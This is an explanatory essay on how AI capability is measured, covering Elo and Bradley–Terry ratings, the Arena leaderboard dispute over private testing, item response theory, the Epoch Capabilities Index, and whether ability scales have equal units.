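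The rating ceiling depends on the game. The parameters of Jones's fitted curves put perfect play about 240 points above random play on a 3×3 Hex board and about 1,860 points above it on a 9×9 board. (His text describes a steeper increase of 500 points per board size, but the parameters give 270.) Nobody knows where the ceiling is for chess or Go. The trend can't be used to predict it either, because the best ratings in Connect Four and Pentago followed the trend until they plateaued.

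A rating can also stop rising well below perfect play. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) found that in checkers and in Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, ratings rose with the size of the network and then fell. Perfect play can't explain the fall in Oware, because agents trained with other settings got higher ratings. In both games, many lines of play lead to the same few endings, so endgame positions appear unusually often during training. The larger networks learned those positions better but learned early positions, which matter more, worse.

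Draws compress the Elo scale among strong players. Top chess engines make so few serious mistakes that, from the normal starting position, most of their games against each other end in draws. Suppose one engine wins 2% of its games against another and draws the rest. Its expected score is 51%, which corresponds to a lead of 7 Elo points. If it improved enough to win 10% and draw the rest, its lead would still be only 35 points. Tournament organisers get around this by starting games from positions that already favour one side and having each engine play both sides. The same engines then win and lose more often, so the gaps between their ratings widen.

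Elo also assumes that players can be put in order, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Jones gives rock-paper-scissors as a case where this fails and the ratings carry no information. Suppose A beats B in 75% of their games, B beats C in 75%, and C beats A in 75%. If every pair plays equally often, all three get the same rating, so the formula predicts an even split for each pair when the true split is 75 to 25.

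The ratings become more misleading when some pairs play more games than others. If A and B play 90 games against each other and only 10 each against C, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry ratings put A 156 points above B, with C halfway between them. A is then rated above C, even though C beats it three times out of four. If C and A play the 90 games instead, C is rated 156 points above A. Jones avoided this scheduling problem by having every pair of agents play the same number of games.

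Comparing ratings across separate groups of players takes even more care. Thompson and colleagues compare the chess engine Stockfish, rated 3,547, with Magnus Carlsen at his best rating of 2,882. Stockfish's rating comes from a list of engines that play each other, while Carlsen's comes from tournaments between humans. If the two ratings were on the same scale, the 665-point gap would give Carlsen an expected score of 2%. But adding 200 points to every engine's rating would widen the gap to 865 without changing any prediction about games between engines. Only games between engines and humans can establish the distance between the two lists.

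### Ratings from votes

Language models don't normally play games against each other, so someone has to judge which one won. On Arena, a public website that started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a user types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer or declares a tie. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains how the votes become scores. Ranking models by their average win rate would reward those that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena at first used Elo's game-by-game updates, but it now fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and rescales the results to resemble Elo ratings.

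The gap between two models' fitted scores predicts how often users will prefer one model's answers to the other's, if the votes represent the models fairly, the results put the models in a consistent order, and a chain of comparisons links every model to every other.

IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on a Chinese technology site, lists the scores for 16–22 November 2026. On the main text leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, the tenth model had 1,501 and the thirtieth 1,482. By the Elo formula, users would prefer the leader to the tenth model in 54% of comparisons and to the thirtieth in 56%. On the leaderboard for web front-end development, the first and thirtieth models were 186 points apart, about four times the gap on the text leaderboard, so users would prefer the first in 74% of comparisons. The gap is larger when the task reveals more of the difference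 between models.

Small gaps on the text leaderboard are therefore weak evidence that the models have similar abilities. Claude Opus 5.5 had 1,506 points and the much older Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503, a difference well within the margins of error. Users who ask everyday questions may get a good answer from both and choose almost at random. The leaderboard also lists prices but not training compute, so we can't use it to estimate an exponent to compare with those for Hex or chess.

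The margins of error shrink as votes come in. In mid-October, according to IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon had a score of 1,525 ± 9 from 4,892 votes. Five weeks later, its score was 1,520 ± 5 from 27,193 votes.

### The dispute over the Arena leaderboard

Singh and colleagues examined two million Arena comparisons and 243 models. They found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before Llama 4. Since each score contains some luck, the highest of several is too high on average, even when all the versions are equally good. They also found that models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, compared with 3.3% for the small company Reka. Arena had stopped showing 205 models, they found, but officially listed only 47 as retired. Removing models can break the chain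 of comparisons on which the fit depends. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

The researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to see how much luck affects scores. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. In a simulation, privately testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, according to one passage of the paper. Another passage puts the gain at about 50 points with twenty versions.

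Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulated gains came from an arbitrary choice of how widely the versions' scores varied. Its own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which fades as new users vote on the published model. Arena also pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, and said that any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows, under a policy public since March 2024. When a developer has tested more than ten versions at once, Arena plans to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive.

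Arena's figure for the effect of luck alone looks about right. In the November list, a score from some 4,300 votes has a margin of ±10, so its standard error is about 5 points if the margin is a 95% interval. The highest score among 50 equally good versions would on average be a little over two standard errors too high, or about 11 points. Chance could also easily explain the 17-point gap between the identical copies, because each had a margin of about ±20. But the leaderboard is so crowded that an extra 11 points would have lifted November's tenth model to fourth place.

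The larger disagreement is about versions that really differ. In the technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's operators argue that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers select their best model.

On this view, a version that users prefer deserves its higher score and will keep it as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues worry that developers will learn to please Arena's voters without making better models. When they trained a model on more Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an automated judge, so the result may not carry over to live votes. Neither side disputes that the score measures preference, but they disagree about how far a developer can raise it without improving the model in other ways.

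### Elo for office work

Elo ratings are also useful for work that has no answer key. The testing company Artificial Analysis uses them for office work such as documents and spreadsheets. Its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* draws on GDPval, a collection of tasks from 44 occupations published by OpenAI. Models work on the tasks as agents with web access and a command line, and judges then compare the results in pairs without knowing which model produced which. The company's *AI Model Evaluations* lists a similar test, AA-3D, in which models build interactive 3D scenes.

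The zero point of the GDPval-AA scale has moved more than once. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported that Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge in the first version, where GPT-5.2 led with 1,428 points to 1,399 for Claude Opus 4.5. For the second version, of June 2026, Artificial Analysis used a panel of three models as judges and set the work of human experts at about 1,000 points, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. On that scale, a rating of 1,200 means the judges should prefer the model's work to the expert's about 76% of the time. Version 2.1 instead fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A fixed reference model keeps later ratings comparable with each other, but the difference between a first-version rating and a version 2.1 rating is meaningless.

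Automated judges are cheap enough to compare every model on every task, but they have biases. For example, a response can win a comparison by repeating its final answer at the end, although the repetition adds nothing. Human and automated judges also both create a ceiling much like the one draws create in chess. When they can't tell which of two reports is better, they favour each about half the time, so the Elo gap shrinks towards zero however far apart the models are in ability.

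## What does an ability score from item response theory measure?

An Elo scale for language models needs a steady supply of new comparisons from voters or automated judges. Item response theory produces a very similar scale from ordinary test results. Psychologists developed it for education, where examiners may have to compare students who took different tests.

### A question as an opponent

The S-curve formula for benchmark scores comes from this theory, where it applies to one test-taker and one question. In the simplest version, which has no slope, the probability of a right answer depends only on the gap between the test-taker's ability, *C*, and the question's difficulty, *D*:

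*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(*D* − *C*))

A lead of one unit gives a 73% chance and a deficit of one unit 27%. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by e^*C* gives

*P* = e^*C* / (e^*C* + e^*D*)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with e^*C* as the test-taker's playing strength and e^*D* as the question's. Since Elo is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of strength, one unit of ability equals about 174 Elo points. A test is then a tournament in which test-takers play only against questions. Ho and colleagues point out that, similarly, in chess, tactics puzzles have Elo ratings just as players do.

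Item response theory differs from Elo when some questions separate strong test-takers from weak ones more sharply than others. A question about an obscure date may separate them poorly, because knowing the date is partly luck. The full formula therefore multiplies the gap by the slope, α. With a slope of 1, it reduces to the Elo formula. A lead of one unit equals 347 Elo points and gives an 88% chance of success when the slope is 2, but only 87 points and a 62% chance when the slope is 0.5.

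### Placing models that never took the same test

Suppose an early model took only an old test and scored 50%, while a late model took only a new test and scored 73%. A third model, released between them, took both tests and scored 88% on the old one and 27% on the new one. For simplicity, assume both tests have a slope of 1 and the old test has a difficulty of 0.

The early model's ability is then 0, and the middle model's 88% puts it at 2. The middle model got only 27% on the new test, so that test's difficulty must be one unit above the model's ability, at 3. The late model's 73% on the new test puts it one unit above that difficulty, at 4. It is therefore four units above the early model, although the two have no test in common. The formula also predicts how each would score on the test it didn't take: about 98% for the late model on the old test, and about 5% for the early model on the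 new one.

An error in one link of the chain affects every later estimate. If the middle model had seen some of the old test's questions in training and scored 95% instead of 88%, its ability would come out at 2.9, the new test's difficulty at 3.9 and the late model's ability at 4.9. The late model would gain almost a whole unit from another model's contaminated result. Tests with many models in common are less vulnerable to such errors. They are also necessary for estimating slopes, because a single shared model can't show whether a gap in ability changes scores more on one test than on the other.

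Ho and colleagues applied the method to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using each benchmark's overall score in place of answers to single questions. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They fitted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimizing the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The fit uses no release dates or compute figures, so if ability rises in a straight line with either, that pattern was not built in, although the choice of a logistic curve still affects the spacing of the scores.

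The zero and unit of the ability scale are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty doesn't change any prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. The ratio of these numbers has no meaning because it depends on where the zero is set.

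### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to a larger collection of results that Epoch keeps up to date. The collection covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch fixes the ECI scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models were 0.84 units apart on the WinoGrande scale, so one of those units corresponds to about 24 ECI points.

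Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test because it is meant to measure a broad ability that is useful for many tasks. Epoch also notes that the index, like Elo, has no maximum. In theory, a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, though that depends on whether equal differences in score represent equal differences in ability. The index only includes benchmarks scored between 0 and 1, so Epoch left out Elo-style leaderboards such as WebDev Arena.

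Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the effect of slope by comparing WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. In WeirdML, models write machine-learning programs for unusual datasets, while ARC-AGI consists of abstract visual puzzles.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
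| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI is harder than WeirdML for a model that scores 140 on the index, but easier for one that scores 150. Progress also looks much faster on ARC-AGI, although the models are the same. A 10-point lead on the index corresponds to about 140 Elo points on WeirdML and 365 on ARC-AGI.

Epoch now estimates the index with Bayesian statistics, which give a probability distribution for each ability, difficulty and slope rather than a single best value. Epoch publishes the mean of each model's ability distribution with a 90% interval. The method assumes almost nothing about abilities in advance and treats each score as the formula's prediction plus noise. Each benchmark has its own noise level, and the noise shrinks as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. If scores on a benchmark scatter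 by 10 percentage points around an expected 50%, they scatter by 6 around 90% and by 2 around 99%.

The pattern reverses when this scatter is converted to log-odds, where the uncertainty is about 0.4 in the middle of the range and 2 at 99%. A near-perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how able a model is. Epoch counts a score of 100% as 99.9% so that a perfect result doesn't imply infinite ability. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI.

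The two anchor models have no margin of error because their values are fixed by definition. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to the anchors, and intervals tend to widen with distance from them. GPT-5 Pro's interval runs from 148.9 to 152.5, while LLaMA-7B, a small model from early 2023, has one from 85.6 to 103.4. Values also shift when Epoch adds new results. Gemini 3 Pro had an ECI of 154.0 in one edition and 153.1 in a later one, although the model had not changed.

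### How ability grows with compute

To measure returns, Ho and colleagues related ability to training compute, *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the gain in ability per natural-log unit of compute, and *b* reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* within families of models that share a training recipe, so that gains from compute would not be mixed with gains from better algorithms, as they are in the chess data. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta. The slope was 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, averaging 0.168. Pooling all models with known compute gave a higher slope, 0.22, as one would expect if some of the gain from better algorithms was attributed to compute.

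A tenfold increase in compute is 2.3 natural-log units, so on average it adds 0.39 units of ability, or about 9 ECI points. Because this gain is the same for every tenfold increase, the ability gained from each added unit of compute falls steeply as compute grows.

There is little evidence that the gain from multiplying compute by a given factor stays the same within a model family, because each family has only four models. In Epoch's current ECI values, Llama 2 scores 98.4 with 7 billion parameters and 113.6 with 70 billion, a gain of 15 points. Meta trained every size of Llama 2 on the same amount of text, so the larger model took about ten times the compute. In the Llama 3.1 family, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters brought 10 points for about nine times the compute, but going from 70 to 405 billion brought only 3.5 points for about six times the compute.

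The gain falls from 11 points per tenfold increase in compute to 5, which would mean diminishing returns even on a logarithmic compute axis. The line may well be straight, though, because the 8-billion model's interval runs from 104 to 121 and the two larger models' intervals overlap. Ho and colleagues also distrust the low slope they estimated for LLaMA 3.1, though they found no good reason to leave it out.

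If ability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, the odds of success follow a power law in compute, as they do with Elo. With ability, however, the exponent depends on the benchmark, because each benchmark's slope α multiplies every gain in ability. At 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, the odds of success double on WeirdML and rise about 6.6-fold on ARC-AGI. These correspond to exponents of about 0.3 and 0.8, compared with the 0.55 that Neumann and Gros found for Connect Four and the 1.25 for Hex. Language models therefore have no single exponent to compare with those of the board games, even if every point of ability requires multiplying compute by the same factor.

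### How ability has grown over time

Ho and colleagues found that the ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The result did not depend much on which benchmarks they used, and the median rate was 0.54 when they dropped benchmarks at random. Adding the sparse results from before 2023 lowered the rate to 0.42.

Developers were multiplying their compute throughout this period, so such steady growth does not mean that returns to compute are constant. At fourfold growth a year, compute alone would add about 0.23 units. Ho and colleagues attribute another 0.30 to better algorithms, which cut the compute needed for a given ability about sixfold each year. The two parts add up to nearly the whole 0.55 mostly because their method attributes to algorithms whatever growth compute does not explain. The split between the two is very uncertain. The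 central estimate of the yearly saving in compute ranges from fourfold to twentyfold, depending on which family is used to estimate *k*.

Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has grown by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The best non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year. The faster pace follows a speed-up that Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates to April 2024. The table shows some of the record-holders, from data that predate GPT-6 Astra.

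| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

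GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored between 161 and 162, well inside Fable 5's interval. The index can't determine which of the four is the most capable, but it clearly separates them all from the models of 2025.

Many users found the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but the later step was a larger increase in ability score, at about 1.0 unit compared with 0.6 in the fit that includes older data. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel gradual. They also warn that their estimates for the older models are unreliable.

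### Whole benchmarks as single questions

Item response theory is meant to be applied to answers to individual questions. Many developers publish only total scores, so Ho and colleagues use those, which lets them include far more benchmarks but makes the weighting arbitrary. For example, MMLU, an exam of about 16,000 questions, counts as one item. Splitting it into two halves of similar difficulty would make it count twice, even though the models' answers would be the same.

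The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is especially uncertain, because hardly any model does well on them. For example, a model with an ECI of 150 might score 5% on a new benchmark. The benchmark's difficulty would be 164 if its slope were as steep as ARC-AGI's, but 187 if it were as shallow as WeirdML's. At 14 points a year, the best models would reach 50% after one year in the first case and after more than two and a half years in the second. A few low scores aren't enough to distinguish between these cases. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks.

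Their formula also has no term for faulty questions. If errors in the answer key keep all strong models at 90%, the fitted difficulty of the benchmark will be too high or its fitted slope too shallow.

Developers may also train for the benchmarks they expect to report. To check for this, Ho and colleagues compared models' abilities on benchmarks that leading laboratories had reported at least once with their abilities on benchmarks that none had reported. Abilities were only 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is less than three months of progress at the frontier's pace. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences of similar size. Ho and colleagues therefore found no clear sign of gaming, though their test could easily miss a small effect. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more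 aggressively.

### More than one kind of ability

Even when ability scores rank two models correctly overall, the lower-ranked model may be better at a particular task. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, Claude models did better than predicted on repairing software and worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Epoch's Greg Burnham analysed much the same data and found that two dimensions explain most of the variation. The larger one corresponds roughly to general ability. The other, which he named "Claudiness", combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Epoch now also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For example, a model with a general score of 155 can have a mathematics score of 160 if it does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160.

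Adding people to the scale makes the problem much worse. Most people solve nearly all of the puzzles in ARC-AGI but do no better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. No single axis can rank both groups correctly on both tests. In 2026, some researchers therefore gave every test-taker four ability scores, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agent tasks, and older question-answering tests. The test-takers included tiers of humans, from the average person to committees of experts. The best models scored above every human tier on scientific knowledge, but on abstract puzzles they were probably ahead of the average person and behind experts.

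The four-axis version predicted held-out scores much better than a single axis did. But only 6% of its grid of test-takers and benchmarks was filled in, so the researchers had to add assumptions, such as an expert being at least as good as a generalist at everything. Even with these assumptions, four of ten runs placed the human tiers differently. More axes describe the differences between test-takers better, but fitting them takes far more data than anyone has collected.

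Returns to scale can differ between abilities. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed how more than 4,000 open models answered individual questions on six benchmarks. They rejected a single-ability model in favour of one that combines a strong general ability with a separate ability for each benchmark. General ability rose by about one unit with each tenfold increase in the number of parameters. The ability specific to MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, rose by half a unit, and the other five benchmark-specific abilities hardly changed. Instruction-following beyond what general ability predicts depended on how developers tuned a model after its initial training, and hardly at all on the model's size.

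When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by general ability instead of by the leaderboard's average, only one of the models in the top 1% stayed there, though about 90% of those in the top 10% remained in the top 10%.

General ability may rise so reliably with size because it is largely a stand-in for size, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found in data from the same leaderboard. Methods from psychology identify whatever best explains the differences between test-takers, and among language models that is often the number of parameters. Kearns instead built a model in which size influences several abilities, and those abilities, plus measurement error, produce the scores. The dominant factor disappeared, and Kearns's model predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than existing methods based on scaling laws.

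If an ability score mostly tracks model size, we should expect it to rise with compute, but the curve could have any shape. The ECI also measures more than size. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, from April 2026, has 35 billion parameters and an ECI of 145, while Llama 3.1-405B, which is more than ten times larger and nearly two years older, has an ECI of 129.

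## Are the units of an ability scale equal?

Epoch AI describes the ECI as a linear scale on which, in theory, a 10-point gain should be as impressive from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150. Epoch adds that other things people care about need not rise linearly with the index. But it treats a steeper trend as a sign of faster progress, which requires equal units. If a point near 150 stood for less capability than a point near 110, the trend could steepen without any change in the pace of progress.

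No single benchmark can show whether the units of an ability scale are equal. On ARC-AGI, a rise from 140 to 150 takes a model's expected score from 25% to 72%, while by the same formula a rise from 100 to 110 takes it from 0.007% to 0.06%. Easier benchmarks can distinguish between models around 100 but barely distinguish between models around 150. Comparing the two gains therefore requires a chain of benchmarks, and the result depends on the formula that links them.

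### How the curve sets the distances

Researchers don't observe the distance between two models' abilities directly, so they infer it from scores using a curve called the link function. The ECI uses the logistic curve. With a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% on this curve takes one unit of ability, and so does going from 88% to 95%. *Estimation Methods for Item Factor Analysis* (2020) notes that computational convenience typically determines the choice of curve. But the distances are valid only if the curve is right, and *Introducing Flexible Monotone Multiple Choice Item Response Theory Models and Bit Scales* (2024) lists a correctly specified curve among the assumptions of item response theory.

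An invented example shows how much this matters. Five successive models take an easy test and a hard one. The table gives their scores, then their abilities according to three curves. On each scale, the first model is at 0 and the fifth is at 4.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Logistic curve | Curve with a slow approach to 100% | Its mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
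| 2 | 50% | 12% | 1 | 0.72 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 73% | 27% | 2 | 1.62 | 2.38 |
| 4 | 88% | 50% | 3 | 2.73 | 3.28 |
| 5 | 95% | 73% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Successive gains | | | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.72, 0.91, 1.11, 1.27 | 1.27, 1.11, 0.91, 0.72 |

The second curve is *P* = e^(−e^(−*x*)), where *x* is again the slope times the gap between ability and difficulty. It rises abruptly from 0% and approaches 100% slowly. The third curve is its mirror image, so it rises slowly from 0% and approaches 100% abruptly. Progress is steady on the first scale, speeds up on the second and slows down on the third.

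I generated the ten scores from the logistic curve, so it fits them exactly. Each of the other two curves fits them to within about one percentage point.

On a 100-question test, chance alone typically moves a score of 50% by about five percentage points, so tests of that size couldn't distinguish the three curves.

Results from many more models and benchmarks would narrow the choice only if every benchmark's curve had the same shape. If the shapes can differ, no amount of data determines the distances between abilities. *Extended Asymptotic Identifiability of Nonparametric Item Response Models* (2023) shows that relabeling the abilities and adjusting the curves to match gives an equivalent model. For example, replacing every ability *C* with the playing strength e^*C* turns the equally spaced abilities 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20, and adjusting the curves keeps every predicted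 score the same.

There is no obvious reason why scores on chess puzzles, science questions and software repair should all follow the same curve as ability rises. Epoch plots each benchmark's scores against the ECI, and some of the plots look more S-shaped than others, but the data are too sparse and noisy to identify the right curve for each benchmark.

### Equal slopes and the Rasch model

The best argument for equal units comes from the Rasch model, the simplest version of item response theory, in which all questions have the same slope. One more unit of ability adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on every question, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. An AI model with a 20% chance on a hard question would rise to 40%, and its chance on an easy question would rise from 80% to 92%. The unit therefore means the same for every test-taker and every question, just as 100 Elo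 points mean the same against every opponent.

Equal slopes also make the distances easier to test. In the example above, the two alternative curves fit well only because they give the two tests different slopes. If both tests must have the same slope, the worst error grows from about one percentage point to about three, which a large enough test could detect.

Real benchmarks such as WeirdML and ARC-AGI have very different slopes, so the same gain in ability adds more to the log-odds of success on some benchmarks than on others. On ARC-AGI alone, a 10-point gain adds the same log-odds wherever it starts, but only if the logistic curve is right for that benchmark.

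When slopes differ, ability also no longer depends only on the number of right answers. Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position* that two models with the same accuracy can receive different abilities if their mistakes fall on questions with different slopes. Epoch could keep only benchmarks with similar slopes and fit a Rasch model to those, but would have to discard much of its data.

The opposite approach is to assume less. Robert Mokken's 1971 model requires only that the chance of a right answer never falls as ability rises. *Smoothness-constrained model for nonparametric item response theory* (2017) uses this idea to sort test-takers into ordered classes and to estimate each question's curve without assuming a formula. Mokken's approach works for benchmarks with curves of many shapes. It can rank AI models by ability but can't compare the sizes of their gains, so it can't support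 a claim of diminishing returns.

### The same dispute in human testing

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether the units of an ability scale are equal. The psychologist Joel Michell argues that psychometricians assume mental attributes are quantities without testing whether they are. Some attributes have ordered levels but no distances between those levels. Whether ability is one of these attributes is an empirical question, and fitting a model that represents ability as a number doesn't answer it.

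It is possible to test whether ability is a quantity using only the order of success rates. In 1964, Luce and Tukey set out conditions that success rates must meet if ability and difficulty add together the way lengths do. One condition involves three test-takers, A, B and C, and an easy, a medium and a hard question. Suppose A does at least as well on the medium question as B does on the hard one, and B does at least as well on the easy question as C does on the medium one. Then A must do at least as well on the easy question as C does on the hard one. If real results clearly violate this rule, no set of distances can describe them.

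Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied to Michell in 2004 that modern psychometrics does test the assumption that psychological attributes are quantitative. The Rasch model is closely related to Luce and Tukey's conditions, and researchers can reject the model when it fits the data badly. They also argued that nobody can test the assumption in isolation, since every such test relies on other assumptions.

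Michell answered that the Rasch model is paradoxical, because removing random errors, which should improve a measurement, would leave the model unable to estimate distances on the scale. The model infers those distances from the pattern of errors. If test-takers made no random errors, each would pass every question below their ability and fail every question above it, and their results would show only the order of abilities and difficulties.

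The paradox is weaker if the chance of success is a real property of the test-taker. Researchers can ask a language model the same question a thousand times, without it remembering earlier attempts, and count its successes, which they can't do with a pupil. But Jo and Wilson warn that models' errors are often systematic. Changing a question's wording or formatting can shift a model's performance in one direction, whereas item response theory treats such deviations as random noise.

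Jo and Wilson also describe theories in which capability isn't a single quantity. In one, a test-taker either has or lacks each of several skills. Answering 3 + 4 − 1 takes both addition and subtraction, apart from a small probability of slips and lucky guesses. This theory doesn't rank a model that can only add against one that can only subtract, so it doesn't define a distance between them either.

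School tests show what can go wrong in practice. To follow pupils from year to year, test publishers link the tests for neighbouring grades through shared questions, much as Epoch links benchmarks through shared models. Some scales report grade equivalents, which define the typical pupil's progress as one unit per year, so that pupil's growth is steady by definition. Scales based on item response theory usually show larger gains in the early grades than in later ones.

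The choice of scaling method can also change whether the gaps between pupils seem to widen as they move up through school. In the early 1980s, the publisher of a widely used American achievement test, the Comprehensive Tests of Basic Skills, replaced an older scaling method with item response theory. Scores had spread out from grade to grade under the old method, but they bunched together under the new one. Neither pattern was obviously wrong, because there was no independent measure of reading or mathematics ability to check it against. Publishers of school tests can draw on hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, far more data than the ECI has.

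### From answering questions to having the skill

Even if a scale's units are equal for answering questions, they might not be equal for the skill the questions are meant to test. Suppose a driving theory test fits the Rasch model perfectly. Each unit of ability then adds the same amount to the log-odds of answering a question correctly, but each unit might not improve someone's driving by the same amount. People might gain the early units by learning the rules that prevent most accidents, and the later ones by learning obscure road signs.

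Some critics of capability indices object mainly that the units may not be equal. A claim about a skill takes two steps, one from the scores to what the test measures and another from there to the skill itself. Claims about order can hold even if both steps are fairly loose. For example, a person with a higher score on a driving theory test is probably a better driver. Claims about distance need something close to a law at each step. The problem is small for Elo ratings in chess because being good at chess is nearly the same as winning games, but being good at software engineering is not the same as passing coding benchmarks.

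The critics add that benchmarks change along with the models. Designers look for questions that separate the best current systems, and since 2024 they have increasingly chosen mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where the newest models are strongest. Benchmarks released since then also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, on average. Both changes could make progress appear to speed up, though the evidence doesn't show that they explain the speed-up in the ECI.

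Epoch's claim is narrower than the one the critics attack. Epoch claims that the index is linear in a general capability inferred from benchmarks, and explicitly does not extend this claim to software skill or economic value. That answers much of the objection about skills, but it leaves "impressive" without an independent meaning. The guidance is true by definition if a gain is impressive because it takes many ECI points. Epoch would need evidence from outside the index if "impressive" instead refers to what the model can newly do.

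Defenders can also argue that any reasonable curve should give a similar overall picture, since the ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models. This argument supports using the index to summarise which models are ahead and roughly by how much, but it is weak evidence for claims about acceleration, because gradually stretching a scale barely changes correlations. In the table above, the scale on which progress speeds up and the one on which it slows down correlate at 0.98.

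A more direct check would be to refit the ECI with several curves and see whether the trend still steepens in 2024. Another would be to use only benchmarks that existed before each model's release. If the speed-up disappeared, that would be strong evidence against it. Even if it remained, a refit wouldn't answer the critics' point about skills, because it can't show how benchmark performance relates to anything else.

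### ADeLe: setting the levels in advance

Researchers can rate the difficulty of questions beforehand instead of inferring it from models' results. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a system called ADeLe, which rates each question's demands on 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two record how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. A puzzle about what someone falsely believes may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Putting ten easy sums into one question makes it longer but doesn't raise its demand for quantitative reasoning.

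Ratings run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(*l* − 1) can answer a question at level *l*, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. Each scale has a written description and three examples for every level. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o use these to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of 900 ratings, its agreement with a consensus of human raters averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

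A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, estimated from questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher. Llama 3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answers 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding many copies of the hardest questions would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3, as it would if other models were tested. The ADeLe Team regard this as a major advantage over the ECI, whose values shift as models and benchmarks are added, though those shifts can be small, as Gemini 3 Pro's was.

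On these scales, Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while training models to reason step by step improved logical and quantitative reasoning. In both the Llama and DeepSeek families, moving from the second-largest model to the largest brought only marginal gains in ability. This suggests diminishing returns on a scale without a ceiling, but that conclusion too depends on the levels being evenly spaced.

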